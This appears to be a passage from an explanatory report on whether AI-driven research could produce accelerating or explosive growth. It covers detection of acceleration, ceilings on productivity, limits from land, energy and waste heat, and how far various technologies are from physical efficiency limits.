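If generation times have a minimum, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through four phases. At first, AI capability grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the research, generations get shorter and growth accelerates. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, provided each generation still improves AI by the same percentage. Finally, capability plateaus as AI runs out of room to improve. In this account, growth is super-exponential only in the second phase.

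A hyperbola could still describe that change well. Suppose AI capability doubles each round, and the rounds take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, after which they cannot get any shorter. For the first three years and nine months, capability matches Solomonoff's series exactly and rises 16-fold. After that, it rises 16-fold every year. The hyperbola wrongly predicts infinite capability at four years, but it correctly predicts the acceleration that people would have to deal with.

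Ord accepts this defence of hyperbolic models. A hyperbola is likely to fail sooner than an exponential, but by then it may have covered an enormous range of capability. It is still useful if it predicts that range better than an equally simple curve and explains why growth is speeding up.

A hyperbola might fit a whole economy over a narrower range because building takes so long. US estimates imply a 14-year path to a singularity, with growth passing 100% a year in the tenth year, when output would have risen about 150-fold. If every machine took a year to build, growth at that point would be 57% instead of 100%. Unless construction also got much faster, the hyperbola would become a poor fit well before its final years.

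Growth can also be dangerous without accelerating. If AI made research ten times as fast and had no further effect, the growth curve would keep the same shape, but each year would bring as much progress as ten years at the old pace.

### Infinity in one measure of AI

AI capability has no agreed unit, unlike world output, which economists can add up in dollars. This makes it hard to know what a model of AI progress predicts. Chess programs, for example, have improved at a roughly steady pace in Elo points, the usual rating of chess strength. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Whether progress counts as super-exponential can therefore depend on the scale.

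Some changes of scale can remove a singularity, but switching to a logarithmic scale cannot, because the logarithm of a quantity goes to infinity at the same date as the quantity. For example, if a system makes fewer and fewer mistakes until it makes none, the average time between its mistakes goes to infinity, while the share of tasks it gets right only rises to 100%. Ord thinks METR's time horizon could likewise go to infinity if a system did all the tasks in the test perfectly, even though the system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

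AI efficiency could also go to infinity without making AI good at work whose results a computer cannot check, so humans might still do some tasks even after a software singularity.

### Telling acceleration from exponential growth early

A rising growth rate early in an acceleration is not enough evidence of a singularity. Ord gives the example of AI capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, it would reach 120% a month within a year, but there would still be no singularity.

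Measuring the returns to research over a limited range also cannot prove or exclude a singularity, because the integral that determines whether one occurs runs to infinity and returns could later rise or fall. Ord regards returns above one as evidence for a singularity, but not very strong evidence. He would also track whether the returns are rising and how far generation times can fall, and he suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

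Li and colleagues ask how soon an observer could tell accelerating progress from exponential progress, which is an easier question. In their model, improvements arrive at random times and are all the same size. The observer sees them all and knows the starting pace and how much each improvement would speed up the next if progress were accelerating. After a set number of improvements, she must decide which kind of progress she is seeing, with at most a 5% chance of error whichever kind it is.

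| Gain from each improvement | Range of singularity dates (months) | Improvements needed to decide | Average wait before deciding (months) | Average time left (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.5 to 17.9 | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 13.4 to 21.0 | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 9.7 to 31.9 | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 6.9 to 57.0 | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

*Each range covers 90% of cases. The times assume that progress is accelerating and starts at a pace equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months.*

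If progress consists of many small improvements, the observer can detect the acceleration with most of the time before the singularity still left. With only a few large jumps, she has too few to compare, and the singularity may be just days or weeks away by the time she is sure. Its date is also much harder to predict, because one unusually short or long wait between jumps can move it by many months.

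Even if we knew the equation exactly, the time left before the singularity would be uncertain. For doubling-sized improvements, it averages about 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, and in 90% of cases it falls between 2.1 and 7.1 times. This range narrows in months as the singularity approaches, but not as a proportion of the time left. A government that needs 12 months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of being ready has to start while AI still takes at least 5.6 months to double. In the example, the doubling time is already 4.5 months when the acceleration begins, so starting then would be too late for a 95% chance.

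Uncertainty about the returns widens the forecast much further. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a spread of possible returns based on one published estimate. Even when they consider only returns above one and ignore random timing, the median wait for a singularity is 17 months, but 15% of the waits are longer than five years. Returns barely above one produce almost the same data as exponential growth for a very long time, so no fixed number of observations can rule them out.

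Real observers would do worse than the one in the model. They see new products, papers and company statements, and can rarely tell which of these are improvements or how large the improvements are. Even counting new ideas is difficult. Li and colleagues mention the 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, which fell into 372 families of related results. OpenAI withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error.

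Burtsev also expects late detection because, when R first rises above one, extra gains grow very slowly from cycle to cycle and may look like an ordinary speed-up from a larger research budget. Data from a single company could also fail to show the change, because improvements that spread between companies can make the whole industry self-amplifying even if no single company would be on its own. Burtsev therefore recommends estimating the strength of the feedback and the rising difficulty of research over several development cycles instead of relying on the slope of a benchmark.

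## What ceilings on efficiency and resources rule in and rule out

A minimum building time rules out a singularity, but growth could accelerate a long way before reaching that limit. How far depends on how much technology can improve and how much land and energy the economy can use.

People who doubt that growth can keep accelerating cite three kinds of limit. Ideas may get harder to find. Productivity may have a ceiling that no amount of research can raise. Or the economy may run out of land, energy or materials, whatever its technology.

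Most of the models so far include the rising difficulty of research but no ceiling on efficiency. In them, each 1% gain takes more work than the last, but another is always possible. Near a ceiling, another 1% gain may be impossible. An electric motor that turns 90% of its electricity into motion can improve by at most 11%, however many engineers work on it.

Past data can hardly show whether productivity has a ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is ten times today's productivity, and research slows in proportion to the fraction of the ceiling already reached. Progress today would then be only 10% slower than without a ceiling, a difference too small to detect in the US data.

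### When productivity stops rising

Once an automated economy has the best possible technology, it can grow only by copying its machines. A ceiling on productivity therefore stops the growth rate from rising, but the economy keeps growing. The height of the ceiling determines whether the final growth rate is explosive.

Under Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, an automated economy that saves 20% of its output grows by 6% a year if each AI worker costs $150,000. If better chips and software cut that cost tenfold, growth rises by a factor of about 5 (10^0.7), to 30%. If technology then stops improving, growth stays at 30%, which is explosive but exponential rather than hyperbolic. If the cost can only halve, growth stops rising at about 10%.

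| Growth with today's technology | How much cheaper AI workers must become for 30% growth |
|---|---|
| 1% a year | 130 times |
| 3% a year | 27 times |
| 6% a year | 10 times |
| 15% a year | 2.7 times |

*Growth rates are before depreciation.*

Depreciation raises the required growth rate. If a quarter of the machines wear out each year, growth before depreciation has to reach 55%, and an economy that starts at 6% needs AI workers to become about 24 times cheaper.

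Cheaper AI workers have this effect only if they can replace a lot of machinery. Otherwise, the machinery itself would have to become about five times as productive for growth to rise from 6% to 30%.

Growth may accelerate a lot before productivity reaches its ceiling. On the path that leads to a singularity after 14 years, growth rises from 30% to 90% a year in the first nine years, while productivity triples. If productivity then stops rising, growth loses the 22 percentage points that better technology was directly contributing, so it falls to 68% a year and stays there. In practice, productivity gains would probably fade over some years instead of stopping at once.

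The final growth rate is constant only if physical returns to scale are exactly one. If they are lower, growth slows once efficiency reaches its ceiling, because research can no longer make up for the shortfall.

### The argument that gains will run out

In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), Samuel Hammond argues that returns to research will fall towards zero unless there is a major breakthrough. He also cites the economist Thomas Philippon, who found that US productivity has risen by roughly constant amounts, not constant percentages. In Philippon's series, the size of the yearly increase changed only once in 130 years, around 1930, after electrification. On this view, AI would make the yearly increase larger, so growth would speed up, perhaps dramatically, and then slow down as the same increase became a smaller percentage of a larger total.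 Hammond struggles to imagine growth ever staying at 30% a year.

When productivity rises by the same amount each year, growth slows in an economy with a fixed number of workers but speeds up in one that can copy its workers, because there the growth rate depends on the level of productivity. If productivity rises each year by 2% of its starting level, a machine stock that initially grows by 30% a year will be growing by 60% a year after 50 years. So if Philippon's pattern continued under full automation, growth would accelerate slowly. For growth to slow, the gains would have to stop and copying would have to run into diminishing returns.

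Hammond expects diminishing returns to copying. His example is Qatar, where the supply of migrant workers is so large that one more adds very little. This happens when workers multiply faster than the land and equipment they use. But an automated economy could add equipment along with workers, so the example shows diminishing returns to labour, not to all inputs together.

He also doubts that ideas apply widely enough to keep the whole economy accelerating. A better way of making pizza does not help anyone make hamburgers, and once people have had enough pizza they want something else. A larger economy might therefore spread its research over more products instead of improving each one faster. This is a reason for low returns to research, but the economy-wide estimate of those returns, about a third, already reflects it, at least for the rate at which new products appeared in the past. Some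 advances, such as better robots and cheaper electricity, would also help make both pizza and hamburgers.

### Land and energy

Even with the best technology, an economy needs land for its factories and energy to run them. If resource efficiency is fixed, doubling output takes twice as much land and energy, so the supply of land and energy limits how far output can grow.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that buildings and cities cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. That would allow about a 67-fold expansion, which they round to 100-fold. Ritchie (2019), in *50% of all land in the world is used to produce food*, puts the built-up share at 1%, which would allow a 100-fold expansion.

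Farms already take up 44% of habitable land, according to Our World in Data (2024). Leaving all farmland untouched would cut the room for expansion from 100-fold to 56-fold, but at 30% growth a year the economy would reach that limit only about two years sooner. The limit may also be higher, since robots can work in deserts and factories can have more than one floor.

Erdil and Besiroglu give two figures for how much human energy use could grow, and they differ by a factor of about ten. In one passage they compare 44,000 terawatts (trillion watts) of sunlight with 40 terawatts of human energy use, which allows a 1,000-fold expansion. In another they write that people use about 0.01% of the solar energy that reaches Earth, which allows a 10,000-fold expansion.

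Current data support the higher figure. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, or about 19 terawatts, half the figure used in the lower estimate. The planet receives an average of 340 watts of sunlight per square metre, according to NASA Earth Observatory's *Earth's Energy Budget*, or about 173,000 terawatts in total. This is four times the figure used in the lower estimate and about 9,000 times human energy use. Only 48% of it warms the surface, so the energy available at ground level is about 4,400 times what people use.

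To collect all of that, people would have to cover the oceans with perfect solar panels. More realistically, they could cover only deserts and other barren land, about 14% of all land, with panels that turn 20% of sunlight into electricity. At the planet's average level of sunlight, these would supply about 650 terawatts. About two-thirds of today's energy supply is lost as waste heat before it does anything useful, which leaves about 6 terawatts of useful energy. The panels would therefore provide roughly 100 times as much.

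| Limit | Possible expansion | Years to reach it at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Habitable land without farmland | 56-fold | 15 |
| All habitable land | 100-fold | 18 |
| Solar panels on barren land | 100-fold | 18 |
| Energy, lower estimate | 1,000-fold | 26 |
| Sunlight at the surface | 4,400-fold | 32 |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 9,000-fold | 35 |

The limits differ more than a hundredfold in size, but at this growth rate the economy would reach them only 20 years apart. Each tenfold gain in resource efficiency delays reaching a limit by about nine years, or by just over three if the economy doubles every year.

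Accelerating growth reaches the limits even sooner. On the 14-year path to a singularity, output rises 100-fold in about nine years, and by then the growth rate has passed 90% a year. Output reaches 1,000 times its starting level in about eleven years, with the growth rate above 150%. Earth's resources therefore allow growth to accelerate a good deal, but not for many years.

Energy supply now grows far more slowly than 30% a year. The IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* reports that energy demand grew by 1.3%, or 8 exajoules. Growth of 30% would have required about 180 exajoules. Solar power did grow by about 30% in 2025, to 8.7% of the world's electricity, so at least one energy industry can expand at an explosive rate. But it started from a small base, and the Energy Institute's review warns that grids and storage are not keeping up.

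How much a shortage limits growth depends on whether machines can replace the scarce resource. If land's share of output is 10% and builders can keep compensating for scarce land with taller buildings and better equipment, running out of land lowers d from 1 to 0.9. With returns to research of 0.32, growth still accelerates, but more slowly. This assumes output per hectare can rise forever. If it has a limit, growth stops there, however many machines the economy has.

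### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate that this heat now amounts to 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 for the warming effect of human greenhouse gases. They work out the temperature at which the planet would radiate the extra heat back to space:

warming = T × ((1 + 4Q/((1 − R) × S))^(1/4) − 1)

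T is Earth's present average temperature, 288 kelvin. Q is the waste heat per square metre, S is the sunlight above the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre), and R is the share of sunlight that Earth reflects, about 0.3.

| Energy use compared with today | Warming from waste heat | Years to reach it at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 0.1°C | 9 |
| 100-fold | 1.2°C | 18 |
| 1,000-fold | 11°C | 26 |
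| 10,000-fold | 80°C | 35 |

Research that Balbi and Lingam cite suggests that rapid warming of 6°C might cause a global collapse of biodiversity, and that 12°C could make large parts of the planet too hot for people. Energy use would have to grow about 500-fold to cause 6°C of warming and a little over 1,000-fold to cause 12°C. An economy that ran on fusion power, for example, would overheat the planet long before its energy use matched the sunlight that Earth receives.

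Solar power causes less warming, because the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. Panels add heat when they are darker than what they cover. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, perfectly black panels add 0.3 units of heat for every unit of sunlight they capture. If they turn 20% of that sunlight into electricity, they add 1.5 units of heat per unit of electricity, half as much as a nuclear or coal plant that is one-third efficient. The economy can then double once more, which takes 2.6 years at 30% growth.

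On Earth, growth would hit limits on land and heat before it reached a very high ceiling on productivity. On the 14-year path, a tenfold rise in productivity comes with a 1,300-fold rise in machines. If each machine still used as much land and energy as today, the economy would run out of land or overheat the planet first. Growth could keep accelerating beyond that point only if technology saved land and energy or moved industry into space.

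### How far technology is from physical limits

In *Limits to economic growth*, the physicist Murphy points out that some important technologies have little room left to become more efficient. Electric motors are already 80–90% efficient. LED lamps are ten times as efficient as incandescent bulbs, but can improve only another threefold before reaching the theoretical limit for white light. He expects much less than a tenfold improvement in most uses of energy.

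The futurist Anders Sandberg, who has been writing a book on physical limits, emphasises that other technologies have much more room for improvement. A heat pump that warms a house when it is 10°C colder outside delivers about four units of heat per unit of electricity, while the physical maximum is about 30. Rock crushing, a major use of energy in mining, is only about 1% efficient. A typical field turns about 0.1% of the sunlight it receives into food, and farm animals waste most of what they eat.

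Computer chips have the most room to become more efficient. The Landauer limit is the least energy an ordinary computer must use to erase one bit, about 3 × 10^(−21) joules at room temperature. At the level of use that Erdil and Besiroglu assume, an Nvidia H100 chip uses about 150 million times that much energy per operation. An operation may erase thousands of bits, so the real gap is perhaps a factor of 100,000. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, might use less energy than the limit.

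| Technology | Largest improvement physics allows |
|---|---|
| Electric motors | 1.1- to 1.25-fold |
| LED lighting | 3-fold |
| Heat pumps, in the example above | 7-fold |
| Crushing rock | 100-fold |
| Turning sunlight into food | Almost 1,000-fold |
| Ordinary computer chips | About 100,000-fold |

*These are upper bounds. Engineers may never get close to some of them.*

The human brain shows that part of the gap for computing is more than theoretical. It runs on about 20 watts, and if it performs 10^15 operations per second, it is about 20 times as energy-efficient as an H100.

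Erdil and Besiroglu think that physical limits would allow 10^40 operations a year on Earth, enough for 10^17 virtual workers, or more than ten million times the present population. Reaching that limit would take chips about 800 times as efficient as the H100, even with all the sunlight that reaches Earth. But energy would run short much sooner if each virtual worker also needed as much for physical goods as a person uses today. There would then be enough for only 1,000 to 10,000 times the present population.

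The technologies with the least room to improve matter most for the economy as a whole. Suppose half of all energy goes to uses whose efficiency can rise by 20% and the other half to uses whose efficiency can rise a thousandfold. If both reach their limits, the same energy produces only 2.4 times as much output.

People can get more value from energy without improving any single device. A motor that can't become more efficient could drive a lighter robot, and a better medicine may take no more energy to make than a worse one. Over the past 75 years the world economy has grown 14-fold while energy use has grown six-fold, according to the Energy Institute, so output per unit of energy has risen by about 1.1% a year. If that continued after energy use reached its limit, output would also grow by 1.1% a year. Explosive growth would require resource efficiency to rise by 30% a year, and even a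 thousandfold improvement would sustain that for only 26 years.

### Whether the limits matter this century

Murphy argues that growth will end much sooner than most people assume. He extrapolates energy use growing at 2.3% a year, which is close to the past rate and multiplies use tenfold each century. In just over 400 years, people would use more energy than reaches Earth as sunlight, and in about 1,300 years, more than the Sun's total output. He thinks energy use will more likely peak within decades, as fossil fuels decline.

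Economists often reply that services can keep growing when physical production can't. Murphy imagines an economy in which physical goods make up half of output when their production stops growing. If total output keeps rising tenfold each century, the physical share falls to 5% after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. Food, energy and materials would then cost almost nothing, although nobody can live without them and their supply is fixed. One rich person could buy them all and raise the price. Murphy concludes that the physical share must stop falling at some point. If it stops at 25%, for example, total output can at most double after physical growth ends.

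His argument is weaker for food than for energy. Food is a small part of spending in rich countries because people can eat only so much, so it could become even cheaper without anyone cornering the market. But an economy that builds its own workers can always use more energy. Once energy became the main constraint, its price and its share of the economy would probably rise. At 30% growth, this conflict would also arrive much sooner, because the physical share would have to fall from 50% to 5% in nine years.

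An essay in The New Atlantis says the claim that endless growth is impossible on a finite planet is little more than a tautology and doesn't help much in predicting when growth will end. Predictions of collapse have repeatedly failed since Malthus, but the essay does not rule out a future collapse.

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that physical limits will eventually stop growth, but think these limits are too far away to prevent explosive growth this century. Growth rates have risen about 30-fold since farming began, with one bottleneck along the way, when people stopped having more children as they got richer. From this history they roughly estimate a 40% chance that another bottleneck appears before growth speeds up tenfold, though one past bottleneck is very little evidence in either direction. After looking at land, energy and investment, they settle on a much lower probability.

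Resource limits would not stop explosive growth from beginning. Even without any gain in resource efficiency, an economy could grow by 30% a year for at least 15 years before it ran out of land. But the limits could matter this century if growth were much faster than it is today. At 3% a year, energy use would take about 300 years to rise 9,000-fold and reach its limit on Earth. If growth of 30% a year began in 2040, the economy would reach that limit in 2075. Expanding into space would extend this growth only by decades, because at that rate people would need the Sun's entire output in less than 120 years. After that, growth would have to slow because people could reach new resources no faster than the speed of light.

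Fast growth also leaves less time to notice damage. Murphy cites the 1972 report *The Limits to Growth*, whose simulations tended to end in overshoot and collapse because the harm from pollution and depletion appeared only after a delay. If the delay is ten years, an economy growing 3% a year becomes a third larger before the effects of its present size appear. At 30% a year, it becomes almost 14 times as large.

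### Four kinds of efficiency gain

The initial growth rate matters more when resources are limited, because an economy that starts slowly may use up its land and energy before its growth reaches 30% a year. The last column of the table gives the lowest initial growth rate from which the economy can still reach 30% if physical inputs can expand 100-fold.

| How productivity changes | Can growth be explosive? | Does it accelerate? | What stops it? | Slowest start that reaches 30% |
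|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never rises | Yes, if machines and AI workers are cheap enough today | No | Land, energy or waste heat | 30% |
| Rises to a ceiling of twice today's level | Yes, if the best possible technology is good enough | Only until productivity reaches the ceiling | The ceiling ends acceleration; resources end growth | 15% |
| Rises with the logarithm of the economy's size | Yes, but mainly if growth is already fast | Yes, slowly, with no singularity | Resources | About 23% |
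| Rises as a power of the economy's size | Yes, even from a fairly slow start | Yes, towards a singularity | Minimum building times prevent the singularity; resources end growth | About 7% |

*The table assumes full automation, constant returns to scale until resources run out, and no depreciation. The logarithmic case starts with a million machines, and the power-law case uses returns to research of 0.32. Rates in the last column are for the stock of machines.*
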